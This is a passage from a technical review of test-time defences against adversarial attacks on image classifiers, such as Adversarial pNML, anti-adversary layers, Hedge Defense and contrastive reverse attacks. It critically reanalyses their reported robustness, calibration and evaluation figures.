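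This method did even worse under stronger attacks. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the 2018 framework, reports an error rate of 72.3% for it at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for standard adversarial training with the same kind of confidence threshold. A search would also be harder with such a network, because where the probabilities are nearly equal over a wide area, the gradient gives little indication of the way back to the clean image.

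The same two papers report how often errors pass a confidence threshold at twice the training radius, the distance that matters for correcting the standard attack with an equal search radius. Stutz and colleagues applied their threshold to the network of Mądry and colleagues and found an error rate of 45.1% at a radius of 0.03 and 84.5% at 0.06. Chen and colleagues trained their own network and let the system reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. Its error rate rose from 50.0% at 8/255 to 89.5% at 16/255. At the doubled radius, then, most images are close to a point that the network misclassifies confidently enough to pass a practical filter. Both thresholds are more lenient than 0.99, so very high confidence might still separate the right region from the wrong ones.

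Chen and colleagues also found that a prediction's stability under small changes was more informative than the network's confidence in it. Their system runs a short PGD attack on the received image and rejects the image if the predicted label changes within a distance of 0.0055. With the same share of clean images rejected, this reduced errors at 8/255 from 50.0% to 43.3%.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much information confidence leaves out about whether a prediction is correct. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 10 steps of PGD and rejected inputs below a confidence threshold, set to keep at least 95% of the network's correct predictions. This raised accuracy on the remaining inputs only from 53.58% to 57.23%. If the system could have used the probability it gave the true label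 instead, accuracy would have reached 88.75%.

When a prediction is right, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the true label. When the prediction is wrong, confidence is the probability of the wrong label, and the true label's probability may be tiny. If confidence is above 0.5, the true label's probability perfectly separates right from wrong predictions, because it is above 0.5 for every right prediction and below 0.5 for every wrong one. A defender cannot compute this probability without knowing the true label, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate it.

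### Are robust models better calibrated?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary counterparts. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average calibration error was 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. Under PGD attacks, these errors rose to 0.27 and 0.68.

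The value of 0.67 cannot be an average gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that is right 95% of the time and almost always fully confident would have an average gap of about 0.05. The formula Grabinski and colleagues give has an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent would give the largest gaps more weight, which may explain why the numbers are so large.

Under PGD, the ordinary networks were on average more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, while the robust networks' confidence still helped to tell the two apart. This supports the premise of the search. However, the robust networks' advantage largely disappeared on clean images, and the ordinary networks' confidence was almost as useful for detecting errors caused by the gradient-free Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks have adapted too closely to the attacks used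 in their training. They conclude that these networks are consistently less overconfident, but not better calibrated in general.

On ImageNet the evidence points slightly the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 11 adversarially trained models with their ordinary versions. The adversarially trained models had a calibration error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0056 for the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all 326 models in the study, robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. They note that earlier studies used fewer and older models, which can lead to contradictory findings. Models that match images with text were much worse calibrated than comparable ordinary classifiers, with an error of 0.0337 compared with 0.0044.

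Neither comparison settles whether a search will find the right label. Calibration is an average over a given set of images, while the search picks the most confident point in a whole neighbourhood, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on test images and still have a confident error close to each of them. Poor calibration can also be harmless. When only two labels have any probability, dividing all the logits by 2 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75. This changes the calibration and reduces the number of errors with confidence above 0.9, but the most confident point in the neighbourhood stays the same.

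*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes adversarially trained models that seemed robust partly because their confidence was extreme. Rescaling the logits before the attack significantly lowered their measured robustness. A count of confident errors, such as the 26 out of 300, could be too low for the same reason, so the attack is worth repeating with rescaled logits.

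Researchers have since begun to treat reliable confidence under attack as a separate goal. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports both calibration error and robust accuracy for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, the paper's training method had the highest robust accuracy and a lower calibration error than existing methods, so the two can improve together.

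*CalCErt* (2026) goes further and seeks guarantees for medical image classifiers. It estimates how fast a model's confidence can change near an image, then uses that estimate to bound how much any perturbation of a given Euclidean length could change the confidence. A similar bound on the probability of wrong labels would let a defender check separation without relying on an attack to find every bad image.

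## How many examples does a label-by-label search correct, and does a stronger inner attack help?

In 2018, Wu and colleagues tested the Most Confident Neighbor search on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. They chose 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly and attacked each nine times, once toward every wrong label, with 1,000 steps of PGD. They designed the attacks to raise the target label's probability as far as possible, because confident errors are the hardest for this search to undo. They then ran the defence's 500-step search toward each of the ten labels.

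The attack and the search used the same radius, first 0.010 (about a third of the usual 8/255) and then 0.015 (about half). Most of the 9,000 attacks only made the network less confident in the right answer.

| | η = ξ = 0.010 | η = ξ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that changed the label | 352 | 469 |
| Wrong labels that the search corrected | 94 | 114 |
| Right labels that the search made wrong | 27 | 20 |
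| Net gain, out of 9,000 | 67 | 94 |
| Correct before the search | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Correct after the search | 96.8% | 95.8% |

The search corrected about a quarter of the errors at each radius. It also introduced new errors, so the total fell by about a fifth, from 352 to 285 at one radius and from 469 to 375 at the other.

At 0.010, the search left 258 of the 352 wrong labels uncorrected. In all 258 cases, at least one of the ten searches ended at a point with the right label, but the network was more confident at a point with a wrong label. At 0.015, this happened in 326 cases. In another 29, none of the ten end points had the right label, even though the clean image was within the search radius. Either the network was unsure about those clean images, or PGD missed a better point. Most of the failures therefore came from how the search ranked the end points.

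### Two ways the count can mislead

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the right label was nearly always among the labels of the two most confident end points (99.44% of cases at 0.010 and 98.94% at 0.015). But the network alone ranked the right label first in 96.1% and 94.8% of cases, so the search accounts for only a small part of those figures.

The search may not have improved top-two accuracy. A targeted attack raises one wrong label above the right one, which will often leave the right label in second place. If that happened in all 352 cases, the base model's top two would always have included the right label, and the search would have lowered top-two accuracy from 100% to 99.44%. Wu and colleagues do not report the base model's top-two accuracy, so we cannot tell whether the search raised or lowered it.

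A second difficulty is that the test counts attacks, while robust accuracy counts images, and an image counts as an error if any of its nine attacks succeeds. In their rejection experiment on the same network, Wu and colleagues found an error for 11% of images at 0.010, whereas only 3.9% of the 9,000 attacks in this test changed the label. The two experiments used different PGD settings, but together they suggest that an attacker could push each vulnerable image to about three wrong labels.

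Suppose an attacker can make the network label a photograph of a cat "dog", "frog" or "deer", and the search corrects the first two. That adds two corrected attacks to the count, but the attacker can still succeed with the third, so robust accuracy doesn't improve. The 94 corrections at 0.010 could therefore have made anywhere from 0 to 94 images robust, and the 27 new errors could have made anywhere from 0 to 27 images vulnerable. Over these 1,000 images, robust accuracy could have changed by anything from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 9.4.

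Wu and colleagues also computed all the attacks on the base model. Their attacker partly accounts for the defence by looking for confident errors, but does not work out where the ten searches will end.

### One gradient step toward each label

Pesso, Bibas and Feder (2021), in *Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, derived nearly the same procedure from information theory. Their learner must assign probabilities to an unknown label without assuming anything about how the label was chosen, so an adversary may have chosen it. They compare this learner with a reference learner that knows the true label but must use a model from a fixed set. Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, calls the reference learner a genie.

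Let $p_i$ be the probability that the genie would give to label $i$ if $i$ were the true label, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the ordinary learner gives it. The learner's regret is

$$R_i = \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The learner wants the smallest possible regret in the worst case. The solution is to divide each of the genie's probabilities by their total:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

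The regret is then $\log \sum_j p_j$ whichever label is true. Any other set of probabilities would give at least one label a lower probability, and the regret would be higher if that label were true. This method is called predictive normalized maximum likelihood, or pNML.

An earlier version for neural networks trained the network separately for each possible label of the test image. *Deep pNML* (2019) reports that this made the errors less extreme but did not noticeably improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with the one-step method. At an attack radius of 0.05, the average log-loss was 1.72, compared with 3.22 for the ordinary network. Even the genie, which was trained on the true label, classified only 53% of the images correctly at that radius.

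Adversarial pNML, the 2021 defence, leaves the network alone and changes the image. For each label $i$, it takes one targeted gradient step from the received image $x$:

$$x_i = x - \xi\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x,i).$$

It then records $p_i = F(x_i)_i$, the probability that the base model gives to label $i$ on the image altered to favour $i$. It repeats this for every label, normalises the results and outputs the label with the highest value.

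For example, suppose a classifier has three labels and scores each one on the image altered toward it, giving "dog" 0.81, "cat" 0.72 and "frog" 0.27 (again with invented numbers). The scores add up to 1.80, and can exceed 1 because each comes from a different image. Normalising gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, so the system outputs "dog".

Dividing by the same total cannot change which label the defence picks. So the defence is essentially the Most Confident Neighbor search with one step instead of 500, and a CIFAR-10 image needs 10 gradient computations instead of 5,000. Pesso and colleagues add that a defender can skip the least likely labels with little loss of robustness.

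The regret guarantee covers the probability of the true label, but it doesn't ensure that the learner's answer is correct. In the example, if the image shows a cat, the genie gives "cat" a probability of 0.72 and the learner gives it 0.40. That is within the guaranteed factor of 1.8, but the learner's answer is still wrong. The evidence that the defence works therefore comes from its experiments.

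### Results on three sets of images

For CIFAR-10, Pesso and colleagues used a network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), trained adversarially with 500,000 additional unlabelled photographs. The search radius was 0.03 and the attack radius 0.031. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 5 random starts. The adaptive attack had the same budget and included the defence in its calculations, but computed gradients as if the refinement step left the image unchanged.

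The ImageNet experiments used a network that other researchers had adversarially trained at 4/255, with only 100 of the 1,000 labels and a search radius of 3/255. Other experiments used MNIST handwritten digits, where attackers are usually allowed a much larger radius of 0.3.

| Images and attack radius | Attack | Base model | With Adversarial pNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None | 89.7% | 88.1% |
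| | One-step | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| | PGD | 62.7% | 67.2% |
| | Adaptive | not applicable | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | One-step | 44.3% | 49.0% |
| | PGD | 42.9% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | PGD | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| | Adaptive | not applicable | 19.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| | Adaptive | 89.8% | 90.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence raises accuracy by 4.5 points under PGD and by 3.7 points when each system faces the strongest attack tried on it. It lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points. If every error counts the same, the defence is worth using only when attackers have altered more than about 30% of the images, because $1.6/(1.6+3.7) \approx 0.30$.

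Pesso and colleagues report their largest improvement, 5.7 points, on ImageNet at 4/255. They measured it on 5,000 images under ordinary PGD, and their main comparison has no adaptive result at that radius. At 8/255, they ran the adaptive attack on only 100 images, one per label. The gain there was 3 points, or 3 images, which chance alone could easily produce in a sample that small.

They also plot ImageNet accuracy under the adaptive attack at a range of radii. The defended system does better from 0.016 (about 4/255) upward, and its largest gain is 6.4 points, at 0.024. Bibas describes what appears to be the same experiment but puts the largest gain at 7.0 points, at 0.016. This is some evidence that the defense helps against an adaptive attack on ImageNet near the radius of the 5.7-point result, though neither account gives the number of images used for the plot.

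On CIFAR-10, the benefit under PGD depended on the attack radius. It peaked at 8.8 points at a radius of 0.05, but at 0.010 the defence made the network 0.6 points less robust. Pesso and colleagues attribute this loss to the search radius of 0.03 being larger than the attack radius, so that a step toward a wrong label can do more damage than the attacker could.

Bibas also tests the defence on a weaker CIFAR-10 network, where it raises accuracy under PGD from 37.4% to 45.7% with no loss of clean accuracy. This is the largest improvement at the standard radius, but Bibas reports no adaptive attack on that network.

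### Was the baseline too high?

The 62.7% robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 base model agrees with the 62.5% that Carmon and colleagues had measured themselves. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, had already reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 59.53% with AutoAttack. That is about 3 points lower, a difference nearly as large as the defence's 3.7-point gain.

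In their results, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size left accuracy at 61.74%. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with one computed from the logits lowered it to 60.64%. Targeting nine wrong labels in turn lowered it to 59.54%, and the other attacks in the set contributed almost nothing. Across several collections of photographs, the targeted version of this PGD attack beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons.

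*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to explain why targeting each label helps. The image has only one adjustable number, and the classifier has three labels. Moving the number left lets label 2 overtake the true label, while moving it right raises label 1's score but never above the true label's. An untargeted attack that starts on the right keeps raising label 1's score and gets stuck. With two random starts, the untargeted attack succeeds 75% of the time, whereas an attack that targets both wrong labels in turn always succeeds.

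They prove that this holds for any linear classifier, provided the attack can try every wrong label and the set of allowed changes is convex (it has no dents or gaps). In their test on a million random linear classifiers with three labels, untargeted PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the possible errors overall, but only 92.39% when a single wrong label was within reach. A good classifier leaves few wrong labels within reach, so untargeted PGD tends to overstate the robustness of good classifiers in particular.

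The attacker and defender in the 2021 experiments were therefore unevenly matched. The defence tried every label, while the PGD attack only lowered the probability of the true label. The adaptive attack had the same limitation.

The defended system's 66.4% can't be fairly compared with the base model's 59.5%, because the base model was tested against a stronger attack. The defense would still show a gain if that attack also lowered the defended figure by about 3 points, but not if it lowered it by 7.

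Bibas's thesis hints at which is more likely. It reports results for the same defence on the same network under a weaker attack, with 20 steps and no random restarts. Increasing the attack to 200 steps and 5 restarts lowered the measured accuracy as follows.

| CIFAR-10 test | 20 steps, no restarts | 200 steps, 5 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, PGD | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Defended, PGD | 67.3% | 67.2% |
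| Defended, adaptive | 68.6% | 66.4% |

The extra effort lowered the base model's accuracy by 0.4 points and the defended system's accuracy under the adaptive attack by 2.2 points. With the smaller budget, the adaptive attack did worse than ordinary PGD, and Bibas calls it unsuccessful. Since an informed attacker can always use the simpler attack, this suggests that the adaptive attack optimised poorly and that a better one might lower the defended system's accuracy further.

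Bibas argues the opposite after trying nine combinations of step size and step count, with up to 60 steps. Accuracy under the adaptive attack stayed between 67.3% and 68.2%, and Bibas takes this stability as a sign that the attack is strong. But the test used only 600 images, so the sampling error is about 2 points. Accuracy could also be stable because the same obstacle limits the attack at every setting.

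Pesso and colleagues also argue that the gain is real because the defended system held up against HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only the model's labels and so does not depend on its gradients. HopSkipJump left the base model at 78.8% accuracy and the defended system at 84.8%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack was weak even against the base model. Square Attack, which uses the model's probabilities, left the same network at 66.63% in Croce and Hein's run. RayS, which also sees only labels, left it at 67.61% in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021), more than 11 points lower than HopSkipJump did.

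Under HopSkipJump with an attack radius of 0.13, the defended system had an advantage of 49.1 points. But Pesso and colleagues note that at large radii this attack is much less effective against their defence than a gradient-based one.

### More precise searches did slightly worse

If search-based correction works because the most confident nearby point has the right label, a better search should correct more images. Pesso and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the search's single step with several smaller ones.

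| Steps in the search | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 67.26% |
| 2 | 0.015 | 66.89% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 66.86% |

The differences are small. On the full test set of 10,000 images, 0.40 points is a net change of 40 images. The table shows no benefit from a stronger inner attack, but it is only weak evidence that one does harm. It also stops at four steps, far fewer than the 500 that Wu and colleagues used. The attack was ordinary PGD, and the order might be different against an adaptive attack.

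Pesso and colleagues had expected the decline, and they give two reasons why a step toward the true label should have a larger effect than a step toward the attacker's label.

One possible explanation is that PGD raises the wrong label's probability until it is at or near a local peak. Another step toward that label then adds little, while a step toward the true label can move the image away from the peak. The CIFAR-10 results fit this. The defence raised accuracy by 4.5 points against PGD but lowered it by 0.4 points against the one-step attack, which usually stops short of a peak. *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* (2019) describes a similar pattern on ImageNet for a defence that smooths the image before classifying it. As the attack went from 1 to 100 steps, the defended network's accuracy fell and then recovered, while the undefended network's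 accuracy fell and then levelled off. An attacker facing such a defence may therefore do best with a moderate number of steps, but Pesso and colleagues report no results between 1 step and the full PGD attack.

But this explanation may not cover every pixel, because the defender's search can go past the attacker's limit. Where the attacker stopped only because a pixel had reached the limit, the wrong label's probability may still be rising, and the defender's step toward that label continues from there. Only the pixels where PGD stopped inside the limit are at a true peak. Pesso and colleagues therefore claim the effect for some dimensions of the image, but they don't measure how many.

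Their other reason is overshoot. They argue that confident regions for a wrong label are small and unstable, so a single long step toward that label, with its direction fixed at the start, often lands outside them. The region of the true label is larger, so the same kind of step is more likely to land inside it. Smaller steps follow the gradient more closely and miss the wrong region less often, which would explain the fall from 67.26% to 66.86%.

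To show that both effects can occur, Pesso and colleagues trained a small network on artificial points in a plane, with one class clustered around the centre and the other around a circle. In one picture, the attacked point sits at a peak for the wrong label, so the step toward that label achieves nothing. In the other, the step toward the wrong label goes in a bad direction. Two hand-picked cases in two dimensions cannot show how often either effect occurs in photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each.

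### What it means to rely on an imprecise search

The argument from separation concerns the most confident point within the search radius, so a search that gains accuracy by overshooting and missing that point needs a different justification. If the decline in the table is real, some of the corrected images get the right label only because of an error in the optimisation, and a perfect search would misclassify them.

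Because the defence takes one fixed step per label, the attacker also has a specific target. The attacker only has to find an image from which the step toward the wrong label happens to succeed, rather than a wrong region that withstands every possible search. PGD on the base model does not search for such images, so its results are weak evidence of how rare they are.

A stronger inner attack helps in adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that robust accuracy rose by 2.59 points when the number of attack steps in training increased from 4 to 8, by another 0.75 from 8 to 10, and by another 0.51 from 10 to 16. The trainer knows the correct label, so every harmful change the attack finds is a useful training example. With a weak attack, the network may instead learn to make its errors harder for that attack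 to find.

A defender at test time doesn't know the correct label, so they have to strengthen the search toward all labels equally. The answer is right when the highest confidence found for the right label, $s_y$, exceeds the highest found for any wrong label, $s_w$. More steps tend to raise both, and accuracy improves only if $s_y$ rises past $s_w$ more often than the reverse. This also makes it hard to guess what a better search would have done in the 2018 test. In the 258 failures at 0.010, the search had already found a point with the right label, and a better search might have raised the confidence for that label or for the wrong label that beat it.

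Related defences suggest that most of the benefit comes in the first few steps. Wu, Pan and colleagues, whose defence runs one search for all labels together, found that its effect levelled off after a few steps. Croce and Hein retested a classifier that is also a generative model and can refine an image for several steps before classifying it. At 8/255, its developers had reported robust accuracy of 19.8% with no refinement, 41.8% with one step and 47.6% with ten. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 6.4%, 8.2% and 9.9%. Ten steps still helped, but by less than 4 points instead of almost 28, and they lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points. At 4/255, the benefit of ten steps shrank from 21.8 points to 5.4.

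## What if the defence does not try each label in turn?

Four defences from 2021 run a single attack on each input instead of trying each label in turn. The attack's goal varies between defences, and that goal limits what each defence could correct even if the attack always succeeded.

### Raising confidence in the predicted label

The simplest choice is to take the label that the base model already predicts and make the model more confident in it. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, call this an anti-adversary layer, because it moves the image in the opposite direction to an ordinary attack. For an input $x$ with predicted label $\hat y(x)$, the layer looks for

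$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta} L\big(x+\zeta,\ \hat y(x)\big),$$

and the system classifies $x+\gamma$. In practice the layer takes two steps of size $\alpha = 0.15$ from the received image:

$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L\big(x+\gamma^{k},\ \hat y(x)\big).$$

There is no search radius. Two steps can change a pixel value by 0.30, nearly ten times the usual attack radius of 8/255.

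Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the base model labels it "dog". The layer's search, solved exactly, finds the input to which the model gives the highest probability of "dog". If that probability is above 0.5, no other label can match it, and the system still answers "dog". A trained classifier easily meets this condition, because any clear photograph of a dog is enough and the search has no distance limit. An exact version of the layer therefore gives every input the same label as the base model, so it neither corrects nor introduces errors.

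The real layer's large steps can overshoot and change a label. Croce and colleagues found that this is rare and stops when the steps are smaller. This is consistent with the results on clean images, where the layer changed accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points on the five CIFAR-10 networks that Alfarra and colleagues tested.

Yet the same five networks appeared far more robust with the layer. The best was trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training that also disturbs the model's parameters. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 60.53% to 79.21%. The average gain was about 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

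Alfarra and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the complete defended system, which is normally the right way to test a defence, and measured 79.21% accuracy. But the attack missed many images that fool the system. AutoAttack had already reduced the base model's accuracy to 60.53%, and the defended system gives nearly every image that fools the base model the same wrong label. An attacker could submit those images and reduce the defended system's accuracy to about 60.5% as well. Croce and colleagues explain that AutoAttack does poorly here because the defence's added layer makes the model highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss that the attack is meant to increase.

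Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that whatever fools the base model also fools the defended one. This implies that the defended system cannot be more robust than the base model, so the base model's robust accuracy is an upper bound on the defended system's, not a lower bound as they conclude.

They also found that measured accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 74.47% with one step in the layer to 79.21% with two. They take this as a sign that a better solution makes the model more robust. But the best possible solution does not change the boundary, so the extra steps more likely hide the boundary better.

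Hiding the boundary can still stop some attackers. One attack, NES, estimates gradients from the probabilities the system returns. With 10,000 queries per image, it cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 4.8%, but only to 72.7% when the layer was in place. An attacker who sees only labels should notice no difference, because the layer doesn't change them. In a test on 100 images, one label-only attack left accuracy at 86% with or without the layer, and another left it at 86% with the layer and 85% without. This is weak evidence, because accuracy on the clean images was only 88%, so the attacks had barely worked in either case.

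### The theorem about SimBA

Alfarra and colleagues support the layer with a theorem about SimBA, an attack that uses only the model's probabilities. In the version they analyse, SimBA picks one pixel value at random, tries raising it and lowering it by a step $s$, and keeps whichever image has the highest loss.

They first calculate how long the attack takes without the layer. Suppose that the loss has a maximum $L_{\max}$ and a starting value $L_0$, and that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved. Let $n$ be the number of pixel values and $\rho$ a small target, with $s < \rho/(nM)$. Then the expected gradient, measured by the sum of its entries' sizes, falls below $\rho$ at some point if the number of steps exceeds

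$$K = \frac{L_{\max}-L_0}{\left(\frac{\rho}{n}-\frac{Ms}{2}\right)s}.$$

Now suppose that the layer answers each of the attacker's steps with a step of size $(1-c)s$ on the same pixel value, in the opposite direction. The attack then advances by only $cs$ at a time. For $c$ between 0 and 1, the number of steps grows by the factor

$$G(c) = \frac{\frac{\rho}{n}-\frac{Ms}{2}}{\left(\frac{\rho}{n}-\frac{cMs}{2}\right)c} > 1 .$$

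If the layer's step is half the size of the attacker's, $G$ lies between 1.33 and 2, depending on $s$. If the layer's step is at least as large as the attacker's, the attack makes no progress, so the number of steps it needs is infinite.

The proof relies on two further assumptions: the base model classifies the input correctly, and if moving a pixel value one way raises the loss, moving it the other way lowers it.

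Parts of the proof are far from how the defence works. The layer receives only an image, with no information about which pixel value the attacker is testing, and in the experiments it changes all the pixel values at once. The proof also subtracts the layer's step from the attacker's working image, but in a real attack the layer leaves that image unchanged and starts afresh with every query. Once the classifier mislabels an altered image, the proof's assumption of correct classification fails and the layer starts to strengthen the error.

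The theorem also does not show that the attack needs more steps. $K$ steps are enough to reach a small gradient, but fewer might be enough too, so a larger $K$ does not mean the attack must take longer. Reaching a small gradient also does not guarantee a wrong label. The theorem describes how a defence might slow one kind of search, and it could hold even if every adversarial example stayed where it was.

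### Raising the loss on every label

Hedge Defense, the method of Wu, Pan and colleagues, attacks all $C$ labels together within a search radius:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|\le\xi}\ \sum_{c=1}^{C} L(z,c) = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|\le\xi}\ -\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log F(z)_c .$$

The search starts from a random point within 8/255 of the input and takes 20 steps of 4/255.

This objective raises the loss on the right label too, which looks self-defeating. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all fall. The derivative with respect to the logit $o_c$ of label $c$ is

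$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o_c}\sum_{k=1}^{C} L(z,k) = C\,F(z)_c - 1 .$$

The objective therefore pushes up the logits of labels with a probability above $1/C$ and pushes down the rest. In the earlier invented example, the model gave "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.42. Both are above 0.1, so the objective pushes both logits up, whereas the entropy objective pushed the "cat" logit slightly down. If the "cat" logit responds more strongly to the change in the image, it can overtake the "dog" logit.

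A perfect solution takes a misclassified input to the point within the radius where the model's probabilities are furthest from equal, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. This measure does not favour the right label. With only two labels, it is largest where the model is most confident, so a perfect solution is the same as the Most Confident Neighbor. With ten labels, it depends mostly on the least likely ones, because it rises with the sum of the labels' negative log probabilities. If one label has a probability of 0.97 and the other nine share the rest equally, the sum is about 51. If two labels have about 0.55 and 0.45 and the other eight have 0.0001 each, it is about 75. A perfect solution may therefore be a point where the model splits nearly all the probability between two labels, even if at another point it gives nearly all of it to one.

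Wu, Pan and colleagues expect the search to help because adversarial training protects only the right label, so the loss on that label should change more slowly near a training image than the losses on wrong labels. When the defence attacks all the labels at once, the labels whose losses change fastest dominate the gradient, so a wrong prediction should change before a right one does.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has two labels and one input number. The correct label is "plus" when the number is above 0 and "minus" when it is below, but the trained model's boundary is slightly too far to the right. Suppose the boundary is at 0.4 and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. The attacker moves an input from 1.2 to 0.2, and the model labels it "minus". At 0.2, the score for "plus" rises gently to the right and the score for "minus" falls steeply. Lowering the sum of the two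 scores therefore moves the input right, and a move of 1 returns it to 1.2. If the correct label's score had the steeper slope, lowering the sum would move the input further left.

This calculation adds up raw scores, while the real defence uses cross-entropy on softmax probabilities. With two labels, the summed cross-entropy depends only on the gap between the two logits, and it grows with the gap whichever label is ahead. At 0.2, "minus" is ahead, and its lead grows to the left. Within a distance of 1, the sum is therefore largest at −0.8, where the model still outputs "minus". So in this small model the actual objective would make the error worse. With more labels, the right one might gain, but only experiments can show how often it does.

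In one such experiment, Wu, Pan and colleagues used PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 8,492 clean test images correctly. PGD changed the label of 2,908 of them. They then attacked the network's predictions on all the altered images:

| Prediction on the altered image | Images | Second attack changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,908 | 2,889 (99%) |
| Right | 5,584 | 2,551 (46%) |

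Wrong predictions were easier to change than correct ones. This is partly to be expected, because each wrongly classified image lies within the attack radius of a clean image that the network classifies correctly, so at least one perturbation within that radius always restores the true label. The attacks returned 1,928 of the 2,908 wrong predictions (66%) to the true label. A defence that attacked every prediction and accepted the new label would correct those 1,928 images but make 2,551 correct predictions wrong, a net loss of 623, so Hedge Defense has to be more selective.

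Measurements suggest that the outcome depends on which label has the steeper slope. The wrong label was usually steeper than the right one on images that Hedge Defense corrected, while the reverse was usually true on images that it spoiled.

The main experiments used nine attacks at 8/255, computed on the base model. On the strongest network, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.10% to 90.62%. When counting only images classified correctly under all nine attacks, it raised accuracy by just 2.5 points, from 66.15% to 68.61%, while random noise of the same size reached 66.24%. On an ImageNet network under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, accuracy rose from 33.18% to 38.54%.

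Much of the apparent gain came from attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, because they leave the image close to the decision boundary. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. On an ordinary network, random noise alone raised accuracy under FAB from 0.04% to 84.37%. Under PGD, the same network stayed at 0% even with Hedge Defense, so the method depends on an adversarially trained base model.

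Wu, Pan and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the network of Carmon and colleagues. It lowered the defended accuracy from 66.38% to 65.78%. Without the defence, the network's accuracy under PGD was 63.17%.

### Restoring agreement between views of an image

The reverse attack of Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, uses no class labels. It relies on a contrastive loss, which is low when a network recognises that several altered copies, or views, come from the same image. The defence makes four views of the input by cropping it at random and distorting its colours. It passes each view through the base model up to the last layer before the logits, then through a small extra network trained on clean images. The result for view $i$ is a list of numbers $v_i$. The loss averages over pairs of views $i$ and $j$ of the same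 image:

$$L_s(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}\right].$$

Here $\cos$ measures how similar two lists are, $k$ also runs over views of other images, and the constant $\tau$ is 0.2. The loss falls when views of the input resemble one another more than they resemble views of other pictures. The defence then looks for

$$r^* = \arg\min_{\|r\|\le\xi} L_s(x+r)$$

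with 40 gradient steps from a random start, and classifies $x+r^*$. The search radius is twice the attack radius.

The idea is based on the observation that attacks on the classifier also raised the contrastive loss, although the attacker had not targeted it. Mao and colleagues reason that an attack damages the image's natural structure, and that repairing this structure will restore the right label.

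Even a perfect search would only find the nearby image whose views match best. This corrects an error only if the nearby images with low contrastive loss are also the ones that the base model labels correctly. If the network already represents the altered cat as a consistent picture of a dog, the views match and the search has nothing to repair. On average, the search brought the network's internal features only about 10% closer to those of the clean image, so it reversed little of the attack's effect on them.

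Mao and colleagues offer a theorem in support. Let $Y$ be the true label, $X_a$ the attacked image and $Y^{(s)}$ the correct answer to the contrastive task, meaning which views belong together. If $Y^{(s)}$ carries information about $Y$ that $X_a$ lacks,

$$I\big(Y;\,Y^{(s)}\mid X_a\big) > 0,$$

then using it raises an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy. A higher ceiling doesn't mean higher accuracy. The assumption is also hard to satisfy. The defence itself makes the views, so it knows which belong together whatever the picture shows, and this knowledge says nothing about cats or dogs. More generally, no calculation on an image can add information about its label. The search can only help the base model to use what the attacked image still contains.

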